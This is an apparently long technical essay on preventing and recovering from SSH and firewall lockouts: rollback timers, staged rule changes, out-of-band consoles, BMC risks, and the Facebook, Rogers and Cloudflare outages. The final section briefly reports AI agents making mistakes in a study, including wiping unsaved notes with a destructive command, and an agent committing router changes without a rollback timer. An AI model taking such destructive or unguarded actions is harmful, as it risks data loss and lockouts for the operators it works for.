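3. The tool opens a new connection from the operator's computer and confirms the change, which deletes the file.
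4. If the file is still there when the time runs out, the server returns to the previous configuration.

Serokell's *deploy-rs* waits 30 seconds for confirmation by default. The server's part of the program ignores the hang-up signal, so the countdown continues after the original session ends (see Fuchs and Sander, 2020).

The tool runs this test automatically. However, operators must turn the feature off to change the server's address or SSH port, because the tool would try to reconnect at the old one and then undo a correct change. Changes to the address or port are among those most likely to cause a lockout. A poor connection can also interfere with the test. In *Dead man switch for nixos-rebuild switch / boot*, a NixOS user who found the automatic rollback unreliable, partly because of poor connections, shared a simpler timer that the operator cancels by hand.

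### How the undo job fails

An undo job is one more thing that can be wrong, and the operator may find out only after the lockout.

The timer might never fire. `at` can accept a job when atd isn't running, and `atq` will still list it, so a better check is to schedule a harmless job a minute ahead and watch it run. Built-in timers have also failed. In a February 2022 test recorded in Red Hat's *firewalld timeout options does not work with policy*, firewalld accepted a rule with a 15-second limit and printed "success", but the rule was still in place more than eleven minutes later. The fault affected rules in policies, which govern traffic between parts of a network. Red Hat's *Firewalld --timeout argument does not work for policies* describes the same fault with a five-second limit. Some IOS releases had a similar bug, in which the router displayed the revert timer correctly but never acted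 on it.

The restore command might not work. It may name the wrong file, use the wrong service name for sshd on this distribution, run from an account without permission to change the settings, or put the file back without restarting the program that reads it. The operator can find most of these faults by running the command once before the edit, while the backup and the live file are still identical, so the restore changes nothing.

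If the operator takes the backup after the edit, the undo job restores the mistake. This is the Linux equivalent of saving too early on IOS, and it easily happens when the operator remembers the precaution late. Comparing the backup with a file known to be good would reveal the error. Tools such as iptables-apply avoid the problem by making the copy themselves before applying anything.

A timer that is too short can expire before the operator makes the dangerous change. Suppose the operator in the SSH example had spent twelve minutes editing. The job would have run at 09:11, while the editor was still open, and restored a file that hadn't changed yet. The operator would then have saved the misspelled name and restarted sshd with no undo job left. In the MikroTik thread, one user raised this danger as an objection to timers, and another replied that an early expiry would only revert the changes.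 That is true of changes made before the timer expires, but later changes have no protection. A longer timer avoids this problem but also makes any lockout last longer. A short timer can work if the operator prepares the edit in a separate file and starts the timer just before putting that file into use.

Finally, the operator may forget to cancel the scheduled reload or undo job. On a Cisco router, this causes an unplanned reboot. A forgotten `at` job is harder to notice and may do more lasting harm. If the operator had turned off password logins to keep attackers out, the job would turn them on again, and the operator, having tested the change and logged out, would have no reason to check. A commenter on the ipSpace post suggested a script that shows any pending reload whenever someone logs out of a router. On Linux, a script that runs `atq` at logout would similarly show pending `at` jobs.

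## Staged edits to firewalls and SSH

A timer limits how long a lockout lasts, but the operator still loses access until it runs out. On Linux servers, operators can avoid many lockouts by making the change in stages, ordered so that at least one way of logging in works after each stage.

### Allow before deny

A Linux firewall keeps its rules in lists called chains. It checks each incoming packet against the rules in order and stops at the first one that accepts or drops the packet. If no rule matches, the chain's default policy applies. In iptables, this policy is either ACCEPT or DROP, according to its manual, *iptables(8)*. VPSDime's *Commands to allow SSH access in common firewalls* blames the default policy for most lockouts.

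The operator has to add a rule allowing SSH before a deny policy takes effect. With UFW, the operator runs `ufw allow 22/tcp` and then `ufw enable`. UFW accepts rules while it is off, and `ufw show added` lists them, so the operator can check the SSH rule before enabling the firewall.

In iptables, the operator sets the default policy last. The example in Ahosting's *How to Configure a Firewall Without Locking Yourself Out* first accepts the machine's traffic to itself, then packets from existing connections, then new connections to the SSH and web ports, and finally sets the policy to DROP. If an operator typed that last command first, the server would discard everything they typed afterwards, including the command to admit SSH.

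A rule's position matters too. `iptables -A` adds a rule at the end of the chain, while `iptables -I` puts it at the start unless the operator gives another position. If the chain already contains a rule that drops everything, an SSH rule added after it has no effect. Ahosting recommends checking the packet counter beside each rule. A count of zero on a rule that should be matching traffic suggests that an earlier rule is catching that traffic.

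The same principle applies when an operator narrows an existing rule. To restrict SSH to one address, Baeldung, a tutorial site, adds the rule for that address and then deletes the general one. UFW renumbers the remaining rules after each deletion, so an operator who tries to delete rules 1 and 2 by number, in that order, actually removes rules 1 and 3. If rule 3 allowed SSH, the next login will fail. Baeldung avoids this by deleting the highest-numbered rule first.

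### Flushing the rules leaves the policy

`iptables -F` flushes a chain, deleting all its rules. An operator might use it to turn the firewall off or start again with an empty one. But flushing doesn't change the chain's policy, which only `iptables -P` can set. If the policy is DROP, flushing deletes the rule that admits SSH, and the firewall then drops everything.

To open the firewall, the operator must also set the policy to ACCEPT. VPSDime's rescue command flushes the rules and then resets the policy, which works at an out-of-band console. Over SSH, an operator who types the two commands separately should reset the policy first, because the flush may cut the connection before the second command arrives.

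Flushing iptables can also stop an undo job from working. In *Replace default iptables with ufw rules?*, a user added a UFW rule for port 22, scheduled `ufw reload` for a minute later, and flushed iptables. The user expected the reload to restore the SSH session, but had to reboot the server. One likely cause is that the flush removed the rules linking the main chains to UFW's own, so the reloaded rules had no effect while the DROP policy stayed in force.

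A participant in another forum thread, *iptables question*, suggested leaving the policy at ACCEPT and ending the chain with a rule that drops everything. Flushing the chain then removes the drop rule too, so the operator can still log in. But a flush also leaves the server unprotected, and new rules have to go above the drop rule, so `-A` no longer works for adding them.

### Applying a whole rule set at once

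Operators used to configure iptables, the predecessor of nftables, with a script that ran one command after another. The nftables wiki's *Atomic rule replacement* warns that the firewall is only partly configured while such a script runs. The script usually finishes in a fraction of a second, but if a mistyped line stops it halfway, the server keeps the rules applied so far, which might be a DROP policy with no rule allowing SSH.

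With nftables, the operator writes all the rules in a file and loads it with `nft -f`, which prepares the new rules in memory and swaps them in as a single operation. If one line is invalid, the old rules stay in force. The file should begin by flushing the old table, since otherwise the new rules are added to the old ones. The flush is safe because it takes effect in the same operation as the new rules. `iptables-restore` does the same for iptables.

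As with a candidate configuration, this doesn't help if the complete rule set admits the wrong port.

### Why an open session can survive

Linux's connection tracking feature keeps a table of current connections. Firewalls usually include a rule that accepts packets belonging to a connection in this table, so that a server can receive replies to its own requests. The same rule accepts packets from the operator's established SSH session, even if no rule admits new connections to port 22. Without such a rule, the first packet of a new session belongs to no known connection, and the default policy drops it.

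In a Baeldung tutorial, enabling UFW on a rented server without an SSH rule left the open session working, but the next login timed out.

A session can survive this way for hours. In *iptables not dropping existing connections when rule disabled*, a user of the virtualisation system Proxmox disabled the rule that allowed SSH. The firewall blocked new connections, but the open session still worked two hours later, even after the connection table was cleared. According to Linux kernel documentation, Linux by default also tracks connections that were already open when tracking began, which may be why clearing the table made no difference.

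But an open SSH session doesn't always survive a firewall change. Red Hat's *Why ssh session gets disconnect after restarting iptables service ?* describes sessions that broke when the operator restarted the firewall service. UFW deletes and rebuilds its rules when an operator enables it or changes its default policy. Its manual, Debian's *ufw* (2023), warns that this may drop existing connections. An earlier version warned that SSH "will drop", until KarlGoetz, in *ssh will drop" is inacurate*, asked the developers to change it to "may".

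This uncertainty led to an argument about whether to enable UFW or allow SSH first. In *unlcear if ufw can be enabled on remote servers before allowing ssh*, Guenzel pointed out that Ubuntu's server guide enabled UFW first, while Ubuntu's wiki allowed SSH first. Doug Smythies replied that the guide's order was safe because the operator could add the SSH rule from the existing session, which was extremely unlikely to drop between the two commands. That may be true, but allowing SSH first takes no extra effort and doesn't rely on the session surviving.

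UFW now asks for confirmation when an operator enables it over SSH. The request for this warning, *ufw should detect if the command being given will cut off SSH*, followed a chat with a user who had run `ufw default deny` and lost the connection. The prompt appears even when a correct SSH rule is in place, so it doesn't help operators tell a safe change from a dangerous one. Tutorials tell readers to answer "y", and `ufw --force enable` skips the prompt.

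pfSense, a firewall operating system with a web-based management page, has a stronger safeguard. Its anti-lockout rule lets computers on the local network reach that page whatever the other local rules block. It doesn't cover an administrator connecting from the internet, but pfSense's *Troubleshooting Access when Locked Out of the Firewall* points out that someone on site can then make the correction.

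### Testing from outside with a new connection

The old session may survive, so the operator has to test the firewall with a new connection from another machine. A connection from the server to itself tests only the login service. SergeantFTC, a user on the hosting company DigitalOcean's forum, was locked out after moving SSH to port 22. They could still connect to that port from the server itself, and they suspected the firewall.

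A port scanner such as nmap, run from outside, helps distinguish the two possible faults. It reports a port as "closed" if the server answers but no program is listening there, and as "filtered" if a firewall seems to be discarding the packets.

Linux has separate firewall rules for IPv4 and IPv6. UFW normally creates both versions of a rule, but deleting a rule by number removes only one. A login over IPv6 therefore doesn't show that IPv4 works.

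A second login can also reuse the old connection. Ubuntu's *OpenSSH server* describes an SSH client option called multiplexing, which sends several sessions to the same server over one connection to save time. If the operator has turned it on, a second login will work even when the firewall refuses every new connection. Running `ssh -S none` forces a new connection.

### Checking the SSH settings before using them

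If the SSH settings file contains an error, sshd may fail to start, in which case nobody can log in over SSH. Ubuntu therefore advises operators to run `sshd -t` after every edit, before restarting the service.

The risk is greatest with a restart, which stops the working service first. In *restart doesn't test for syntax errors*, a user on Ubuntu added an invalid line to sshd's configuration file and restarted sshd. The old process stopped, the automatic check prevented a new one from starting, and the server refused connections. Ubuntu's older start-up script had checked the file before stopping anything, but Ubuntu lost this protection when it moved to systemd, which now manages its services.

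Reloading sshd, which makes it reread its settings, is safer on current systems. It used to fail in the same way, as Tronde (2018) reported in *sshd failed on config reload*. Ubuntu's developers then made the reload command run `sshd -t` first, so an invalid file now causes an error and leaves the old service running. The tutorial *Change sshd configuration safely* recommends always reloading sshd instead of restarting it.

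`sshd -t` only checks that the file is valid and the server's own keys are usable, according to OpenBSD's *sshd.8*. It would have accepted the misspelled user name in the earlier example, because `AllowUsers mari` is a valid line.

The check also won't reveal that another file overrides the operator's edit. Ubuntu's main SSH file begins by loading a directory of smaller files, and for most settings sshd uses the first value it finds. Suppose one of the smaller files turns off password logins, and the operator turns them on in the main file as a fallback while changing keys. The edit will pass the check, but password logins will stay off. `sshd -T` prints the settings that sshd would use.

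### Adding the new access before removing the old

Operators often tighten SSH by replacing passwords with keys or blocking direct logins to root, the administrator account. The safe order is to set up the new login method, log in with it, and only then turn off the old one.

pixeline (2017), in *Locked out of my production Environment*, turned off root logins on a server whose only administrator account was root. In *Accidentally locked myself out*, a thread on the hosting company Linode's forum, a user recalled turning off password logins too early while following a security guide. Both changes were ordinary security advice, applied before another login was ready.

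While passwords still work, a successful login doesn't prove that a new key works, because the client may fall back to a password if the server rejects the key. Running `ssh -o PreferredAuthentications=publickey` makes the client use only keys.

OpenBSD's *sshd_config* allows more than one `Port` line, so sshd can listen on the old and new ports at the same time.

### Moving SSH to a new port

Suppose an operator logged in over SSH wants to move SSH from port 22 to port 2222 on an Ubuntu 24.04 server. UFW is on, denies incoming connections by default, and allows port 22.

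1. The operator runs `sudo ss -tlnp`, which shows the server listening on port 22, and `sudo ufw status verbose`, which shows the firewall's policy and rules.
2. The operator runs `sudo ufw allow 2222/tcp`. The firewall now admits both ports.
3. The operator creates the file `/etc/ssh/sshd_config.d/port.conf` with two lines, `Port 22` and `Port 2222`.
4. The operator runs `sudo sshd -t`, which prints nothing if the settings are valid.
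5. The operator runs `sudo systemctl daemon-reload` and then `sudo systemctl restart ssh.socket` to put the new port into use.
6. The operator runs `sudo ss -tlnp` again and sees both ports.
7. The operator leaves the first session open and logs in from a second terminal on the laptop with `ssh -p 2222 maria@203.0.113.10`.
8. The operator deletes the line `Port 22`, repeats steps 4 and 5, and makes another new login on port 2222.
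9. The operator runs `sudo ufw delete allow 22/tcp`, tests a new login once more, and closes the old sessions.

A new login needs a port that the server listens on and the firewall allows. Port 22 meets both conditions until step 8, and port 2222 meets them from step 5. If the login at step 7 fails, perhaps because the hosting company has its own firewall in front of the server, the operator can still use port 22 while looking for the cause.

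Step 5 is specific to Ubuntu 22.10 and later, where systemd listens on the SSH port by default and starts sshd when a connection arrives, according to Canonical's *SSHd now uses socket-based activation (Ubuntu 22.10 and later)*. In *Changing Port in sshd_config requires calling systemctl daemon-reload*, teutat3s describes changing the port on version 24.04 and restarting `ssh.service`, the usual method in older instructions, but the server kept listening on port 22. Another user in the same thread ran the commands in step 5 and reported that the port still hadn't changed, so step 6 is worth including.

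Red Hat's systems also require the operator to register a new SSH port with SELinux, a security system that restricts what each program may do. Until then, SELinux blocks sshd from using any port other than 22.

### The same move in the wrong order

Suppose the operator swaps steps 5 and 9, deleting the firewall rule for port 22 before putting the new port into use, and also follows an older tutorial for the restart.

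| Action | Server listens on | Firewall admits | New login |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator allows port 2222. | 22 | 22 and 2222 | Works on port 22 |
| The operator adds both ports to the SSH settings and checks them. | 22 | 22 and 2222 | Works on port 22 |
| The operator deletes the rule for port 22. | 22 | 2222 | Fails on both ports |
| The operator restarts `ssh.service`. | 22 | 2222 | Fails on both ports |
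| The operator logs out. | 22 | 2222 | Fails on both ports |

The third action makes new logins impossible, but connection tracking keeps the operator's terminal working. The correct restart commands would have made new logins possible again within seconds, provided the session lasted that long. The old command changes nothing, and the operator discovers the lockout after logging out. In the original order, the same command would have done no harm, because port 22 would still have been open when the operator checked the result.

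Published tutorials use risky orders too. Wallen (2021), in *How to configure SSH to use a non-standard port with SELinux set*, opens the new port in the firewall and closes port 22 before restarting sshd. Rackspace's *Change the SSH Port in CentOS and Red Hat* restarts sshd on port 2021 while the firewall still admits only port 22. It then changes firewalld's permanent rules but omits the reload that would put them into effect. A reader who followed these steps exactly and logged out would be unable to log back in.

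### What the lockout stories show

People who write about servers often describe SSH lockouts as something that happens to everyone. EPY Host calls the experience a "rite of passage", Ahosting says "Everybody does this once", and DeluxHost's *Locked Out of VPS* begins "It happens to everyone". The user who lost the connection after running `ufw default deny` was told, "Trust me, you aren't the first one to do that."

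Marek's *Don't Lock Yourself Out*, Raspberry Pi's *Firewalls using UFW* and a DigitalOcean tutorial all tell readers to allow SSH before enabling the firewall. Marek also tells them to log in from a new terminal before closing the old one.

These sources are good evidence that lockouts are common and that administrators recognise the problem. The forum posts describe lockouts with causes including a forgotten port, a disabled account and disabling password logins too early. Hosting companies maintain help pages for locked-out customers, and UFW's developers changed their program after a complaint.

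Forum posts, tutorials and hosting company pages can't show how often operators lock themselves out, because none of them count the successful changes. An operator who enables a firewall without trouble has little reason to post about it, so the forums contain mostly failures. Hosting companies also benefit from reassuring customers that the mistake is normal. Tutorials often borrow from one another, so ten pages with the same advice may reflect far fewer than ten people's experience. A hosting company might get a better estimate by comparing its lockout tickets with the number of firewall and SSH changes its customers made.

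Details can be unreliable even when they are often repeated. EPY Host's tutorial gives conflicting accounts of whether the operator's open session survives. Instructions that worked on Ubuntu 22.04 can fail on 24.04. People and language models learning from these texts encounter safe sequences alongside unsafe and outdated ones.

Combining instructions from several articles is also risky, because steps that must be done in a certain order may be in different articles. In *Firewall-ed myself out of my own server*, a first-time server owner described combining advice from several articles and losing SSH access about 20 minutes after starting. The owner wiped the server and set it up again.

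## Out-of-band consoles and other second ways in

An operator who skipped staged edits and timers, or whose undo job failed, needs a second way in. Each of the usual ones bypasses some parts of the management path but still relies on others.

### Serial consoles

Most routers and switches have a serial port, which exchanges text with another machine over its own cable. The port needs no network address, route or firewall rule, so it can still work when all three are wrong. In a data centre, the cables from many devices often run to a console server, a small computer with dozens of serial ports. The operator logs in to the console server over a network, picks a port, and gets the same login prompt as someone who has plugged a laptop into the device.

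A serial console bypasses the device's routes, firewall and SSH service, but the operator still needs a valid login and a route to the console server. Cisco recommends giving each console server two network connections and two power supplies on separate circuits. It ranks the console third, after in-band access and the device's dedicated management port.

The console also needs the device's operating system to be running. Ytti (2025), in *What are folks using for serial consoles these days?*, a thread on the NANOG mailing list, complained that a router's serial port stops working if the operating system crashes or is too busy to respond. Ytti wanted manufacturers to add a management port with its own processor. Phil Bedard replied that Cisco had built a separate controller into its first 8000-series routers, but "no one used it", and it added cost and took up space.

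A console can also preserve evidence. Mahoney (2025) connects consoles to ordinary computers that record everything the devices print. After a crash, an engineer can read a router's last messages even if the router no longer responds.

### The management controller on a server board

Many servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the main circuit board. It routinely monitors conditions such as temperature and fan speeds, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA, NSA Share Guidance on Hardening Baseboard Management Controllers*. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), explains that a BMC runs independently of the server's operating system and works even when the server is shut down. Many BMCs use a standard protocol called IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface).

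One BMC login controls a server's keyboard, screen and mouse, its power, its firmware, its serial console and the disk it starts from, according to *Lights Out*, a 2026 conference talk by HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero. If a firewall rule blocks SSH, the operator can open the BMC's remote screen, log in to the server and delete the rule. An operator who has only used SSH keys may have no password for that server, but they can start it from a disk image on their laptop and correct the files on the server's own disk.

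A baseboard management controller (BMC) bypasses the server's routes, firewall and login service. Restarting the server from another disk also bypasses the credentials and permissions on its usual disk, but if that disk is encrypted, the operator still needs the key. The BMC needs power, a network address, a route and a password. Its network port may be dedicated or shared with the server. If the port is shared, one fault can cut off both.

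### Consoles and rescue modes on rented servers

A customer who rents a virtual machine can't plug a cable into the physical host or log in to its BMC, but many cloud providers offer substitutes through their own control systems. One is a cloud serial console, which connects the customer to a simulated serial port on the virtual machine. It bypasses the same links as a physical console, but it needs a working account with the provider and usually a password on the machine.

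In rescue mode, the provider starts the machine from a small temporary operating system. The customer logs in to that system, opens the original disk, corrects the bad file and restarts the machine normally. This bypasses every setting on the original disk, including its user accounts, but the website or database on the machine is down in the meantime.

Some browser consoles are just SSH clients that run in a web page. In *How i can connect again to my instance?* on AWS re:Post, a customer of Lightsail, Amazon's simplified server hosting, tried to restrict SSH to their own address with UFW. The firewall blocked both their own computer and Lightsail's browser console, which also connects over SSH.

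One answer suggested copying the server's disk and creating a new server from the copy, with a launch script to turn off the firewall. The script runs as the new server starts, so nobody has to log in first. Another answer described attaching the disk to a different machine, a common repair on cloud services:

1. The operator stops the locked machine and detaches its disk.
2. The operator attaches the disk to a working machine as a second disk.
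3. The operator opens the disk there and corrects the bad file.
4. The operator returns the disk to the original machine and starts it.

This method bypasses all the software on the locked machine, but it needs the provider's control system and a second machine that can use the disk. A commenter said that the steps don't work on Lightsail, so customers should find out which repairs their provider supports before they need one.

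All these methods require logging in to the provider. If the provider emails login codes, and the customer's mail server is the machine they are locked out of, the customer may lose these methods too.

### Emergency accounts

Large organisations often check logins against a central identity service and require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. If a device can't reach that service, it may reject an operator's login even when the password is correct. Cisco advises setting devices to fall back to a local account, stored on the device, when the service that checks the second proof is unreachable.

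A local account bypasses only the identity service, so the operator still needs a route to the device. Many devices fall back to the local account only if the identity service doesn't respond. If the service rejects the login, perhaps because someone has removed the operator's role by mistake, the device doesn't try the local account.

Some organisations also have "break glass" procedures, which Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes as a way for certain staff to gain extra privileges for urgent repairs. They help when the operator can log in but lacks permission to make the repair.

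### A person on site

Someone who plugs a laptop into a device bypasses every network between the operator and it, including the route to the console server. They can also move cables, replace parts and switch the power off and on. They still need credentials for the device, transport to the site and a way through any locked doors. If someone else understands the fault better, they also need a working phone to reach that person.

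### Facebook, 4 October 2021

According to *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* in Communications of the ACM, Facebook lost its normal access, its out-of-band access and many of its repair tools in one outage. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening. Facebook published its own account the next day.

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private fibre network called the backbone. During routine maintenance, the system that manages the backbone's capacity issued a command to assess how much was available. The command instead took down every backbone connection. The company had a tool to audit such commands and stop dangerous ones, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

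The failure then spread to DNS, the service that translates names such as facebook.com into network addresses. Facebook's DNS servers are in smaller facilities outside the main data centres. Each withdraws its routes from the internet if it can't reach the data centres, because that usually means its own connection is faulty. With the backbone gone, all the servers withdrew their routes at once, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

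Engineers couldn't connect to the data centres in the normal way, and the loss of DNS had broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. The out-of-band network was down too. Facebook didn't explain why, so outsiders can't tell whether that network shared cables, routers or a login service with the backbone.

The company sent engineers to the data centres, but getting them inside and working took extra time because Facebook designs these buildings to be hard to enter and the equipment to be hard to modify, even for someone standing next to it. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage*, citing the New York Times, reported that staff badges had stopped working and that security engineers couldn't get into rooms with servers. Facebook's account mentions only the time needed for "secure access protocols". If the badge reports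 are right, some of the locks depended on the failed network.

Once the backbone was working, the engineers had to bring services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The company had practised for this in "storm" drills, which deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated losing the backbone.

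Operators usually set a rollback timer when they know a change is risky. This command was supposed to take a measurement, so whoever planned the maintenance had little reason to set one. The audit tool was therefore the main protection. Fred Cohen, a security researcher, called Facebook negligent, telling Communications of the ACM that all tools have bugs and no single act should have such consequences. Cohen was judging from the public account, and Facebook declined to say more about the tool.

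### Rogers, 8 July 2022

More than 12 million customers of Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, lost mobile, home internet or business service for about a day, and many could not call 9-1-1. The failure also cut off the people trying to repair it, according to *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for the CRTC, Canada's telecommunications regulator.

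Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of an upgrade to its core network, which carried both its mobile and its fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter from the distribution routers, which pass traffic to the core. The filter had limited the routes they shared with the core routers. Without it, they sent far more routing information than the core routers could process. The core routers had no limit set on how much they would accept, and they crashed within minutes.

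Rogers had first rated the project as high risk. Its risk formula lowered the rating after earlier successes, so by the sixth phase the rating was low, and staff didn't have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval. But the change involved deleting a routing filter, which is dangerous however well the previous steps went.

Rogers engineers managed the routers over a network that ran on the same core, so it failed too. The network operations centre had no backup link from another company. Staff relied on Rogers phones and Rogers home internet, and only a few had SIM cards from other carriers. They reached the operations centre two hours and seven minutes after the outage began. Close to five hours in, Rogers was sending other carriers' SIM cards to remote sites so that staff could talk to each other.

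At first, without remote access, engineers couldn't read the error logs on the failed routers. They had also made several changes that night and began by reversing the wrong one. Finding the cause took about 14 hours.

Rogers had not turned on automatic rollback on either set of routers, and the consultants were unsure whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. A rollback timer could have restored the filter while the engineers were cut off. But the core routers would already have crashed, and an engineer might have confirmed the change before the damage was obvious.

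Rogers has since built a separate management network with its own routers and cables. It has also bought links from other companies for its operations centre and some of its consoles, and given its incident teams backup phone service. The consultants approved of these measures and suggested adding satellite links for the most important sites.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network carries and filters traffic for many websites. The company also uses its own security products to protect its internal systems, so a failure in those products can keep staff from the tools they need for repairs, as happened twice in late 2025.

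In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) traced the first outage to a change in database permissions. The change caused a query to return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's servers use to detect bots. The file then exceeded a size limit in the software that routes traffic, and the software crashed. Cloudflare Access, a login product that depends on the same software, rejected most new logins until engineers bypassed the fault at 13:05 UTC, more than an hour and a half after the first errors. People who had already logged in kept their access, much as an open SSH session can survive a bad firewall rule.

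Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem. The dashboard where they change their settings used Turnstile, another Cloudflare product, to check that each person logging in was human. Turnstile was down, so customers without an open session couldn't log in. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard and made it less available for another 50 minutes.

Cloudflare acknowledged that in both this outage and a shorter one on 5 December, its security systems had kept staff from the tools they needed. Its break-glass procedures covered only a handful of people and a limited set of tools. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it had added backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services. More than 200 people practised the emergency procedures in a drill on 7 April.

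### Testing whether two paths are independent

A second way in is independent of the first if no single failure can stop both. To check this, an operator can list everything each path needs, from their own keyboard to the device, and look for anything on both lists.

Suppose a small company keeps its router and servers in one rack. The operator normally connects over the internet through the router. As a second way in, the company has installed a console server with a mobile modem. The operator traces the second path and finds these problems:

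| Dependency | What the operator finds | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The console server and the router use the same power strip. | Connect the console server to another circuit. |
| Routes | The modem uses the company that also supplies the main internet line. | Buy the mobile service from a different carrier. |
| Name service | The operator connects to the console server by name, and the DNS server is behind the router. | Keep the numerical address on the operator's laptop and on paper. |
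| Identity service | The console server checks passwords with a login server behind the router. | Create a local emergency account. |
| Door locks | The badge reader gets its list of staff from a server in the rack. | Leave a metal key with the building's security desk. |

Any one of these could have made the console server useless in a lockout, although the modem would have passed a test on an ordinary day. The operator should also check phones and documents. A recovery guide on a wiki behind the router can't be read if the router is unreachable. The Rogers outage showed how much time staff can lose when they can't call each other.

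Some shared dependencies are hard to find from documents alone, such as two companies running their cables through the same trench. Cisco therefore recommends checking management and console ports regularly and switching the management network to its backup connections at least once a year. To test the second path to a single server, the operator can turn off office Wi-Fi, connect through a phone and try to log in by that path alone. Rogers had held emergency drills before its outage, but they hadn't revealed the missing backup link or the shortage of phones. Staff are more likely to find such gaps if they actually lose the main network during a drill, because they then discover what else they were using it for.

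### A second way in for attackers

An attacker can also use a second way in, and may find it easier than the first. A BMC login gives control of a whole server, yet CISA warned in 2023 that organisations often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and network separation for these controllers. In June 2025, CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used BMC program, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The flaw let attackers bypass the login check remotely. *A Historic First*, by Eclypsium, the security company that disclosed the flaw, notes that it was the first BMC flaw on the list.

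In August 2026, runZero announced further flaws in BMCs from several manufacturers, including Dell, HPE and Supermicro. Scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. HD Moore described them to TechSpot as an "under-monitored, under-patched parallel attack surface". Eclypsium and runZero both sell security products, so they have an interest in publicising such flaws, but CISA's listing shows that attackers have used at least one.

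The flaws can also break the separation that out-of-band access depends on. A BMC is attached to a server on the ordinary network and often also to a management network, so an attacker who controls the BMC may be able to cross from one network to the other.

Operators protect the second path mainly by limiting who can reach it. runZero advises keeping BMCs off the public internet and accepting connections only from trusted addresses, a secure VPN or a dedicated management network. Cisco recommends requiring a second proof of identity and sending administrators through a jump server, a guarded machine that records what they do. Each protection also has to work during an outage. Many VPNs check passwords with an identity service on the main network, so losing that network can close the second path as well. Cisco prefers giving the management network its own login service.

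Patching is harder, because manufacturers stop supporting equipment that still works. In the NANOG thread, one engineer reported that Raritan had discontinued a line of console servers, and didn't know how long security updates would continue. Another had old console servers that worked but used outdated encryption, and had got tired of maintaining an extra computer just to connect to them. Mahoney's ordinary computers get updates for as long as their operating system has support, though they take up more space. Another participant, brandon, preferred a very simple management controller over one with a full operating system to maintain. Operators should avoid updating the second path during a risky change to the first, since a failed update could leave them with neither.

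Emergency accounts need care because they bypass the usual checks. If few people know the password, they may all be unavailable during an outage, but each additional person who knows it makes a leak more likely. An alert whenever someone uses the account makes it safer to share the password more widely. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security advice, found that out-of-band systems often lacked good logging, and described small scripts that send a text message and an email at every login. The alerts need a route separate from the main network, or they will fail when it does.

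Facebook's engineering team decided that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That may be reasonable for a company that can send engineers to its data centres within hours. If an operator's only router at a site is a day's drive away, a well-guarded mobile link to the console is probably worth the added risk.

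## The case that agents learn the conventions from text

The basic form of each convention fits in a sentence, such as "type `commit confirmed 5` instead of `commit`" or "allow SSH before turning on the firewall." Manuals, tutorials and forum threads have repeated this advice for years, so an agent's model has probably been trained on everything a human administrator reads about it, and much more.

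Graf (2026), in *Managing Junos Devices with Context-File and JMCP Server*, writes that current models have "extensive knowledge of networking and Junos". The article, published on Juniper's community site, covers agents that connect to routers through Juniper's own MCP server. In one example, Graf asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a single sentence whether every router running IS-IS, a routing protocol, appeared in a certain table on two devices. The model chose the commands itself to list the routers, read the table, look up the addresses the routers would have in it and compare the results. Graf was also able to shorten a written procedure from 17 lines to seven for this model.

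These examples only involve reading from routers. A model that knows this much about Junos very likely knows `commit confirmed` too, but the examples don't show that it would choose that command when a user simply asks for a change.

People also learn many of these conventions from text. An engineer who has never caused a lockout can learn from a manual to schedule a reload before a risky change. If reading is enough for a person, it may be enough for a model. However, people still forget to allow SSH before enabling a firewall, even though tutorials have long told them to, so reading is evidently not always enough for them either.

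Supporters can also argue that better models will close any remaining gap. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) recorded 118 mistakes that AI agents made in a personal collection of files, mostly over six weeks, then replayed five of them on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the fix for each. The newer model finished four of the five tasks, and in three of those four the original mistake did not recur in any run, even without the fix. One of the original mistakes was wiping unsaved notes with a destructive command. In all six replays of it, the newer model inspected the situation and copied the unsaved changes to a separate file first, much as a careful administrator backs up a settings file. Three runs per condition can't show that a mistake is gone, and the original mistakes involved different models. Still, the result fits the view that models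 are picking up careful habits.

Text can reach an agent through its training data, through a site's standing instructions, or through warnings that a system prints while the agent works.

### Training data

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more likely. This gives the model tendencies, which are less dependable than a manual it could consult. If texts about remote firewalls usually put the SSH rule first, the model tends to do so too.

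Agents also learn careless ways of making these changes from text. In *Network Automation with AI and Junos MCP Server*, Ganjian (2025) asked an agent to add an internal address to a lab router. The agent generated the settings and applied them with a tool named `load_and_commit_config`. The tutorial shows no rollback timer. Ganjian then asked the agent to undo the change, and it did so with the same tool. This worked only because the agent could still reach the router.

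A timer would have added little here, since the new address didn't affect the agent's access. Ganjian also advises operators to validate any configuration an agent generates. But a model trained on many such pages gets examples of a request, a commit and a success, with nothing to mark the changes that need more care. The tutorials that close port 22 too early are worse training examples, because they teach a sequence of steps that can lock the operator out.

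A model doesn't have to reproduce the most common version, and a prompt that mentions remote access may well lead it to produce the careful one. But training can't supply facts about the site, such as which address the agent connects from and whether the console works.

### Standing instructions

A site can supply those facts in a context file, a text document that the agent's software loads at the start of each session. Graf recommends including guardrails, short rules about what the agent must or must not do, such as "Never commit configuration changes without explicit operator approval." A site worried about lockouts could add a rule to use `commit confirmed` for every commit and to confirm only after a new login succeeds. The agent would then not have to judge which changes are risky.

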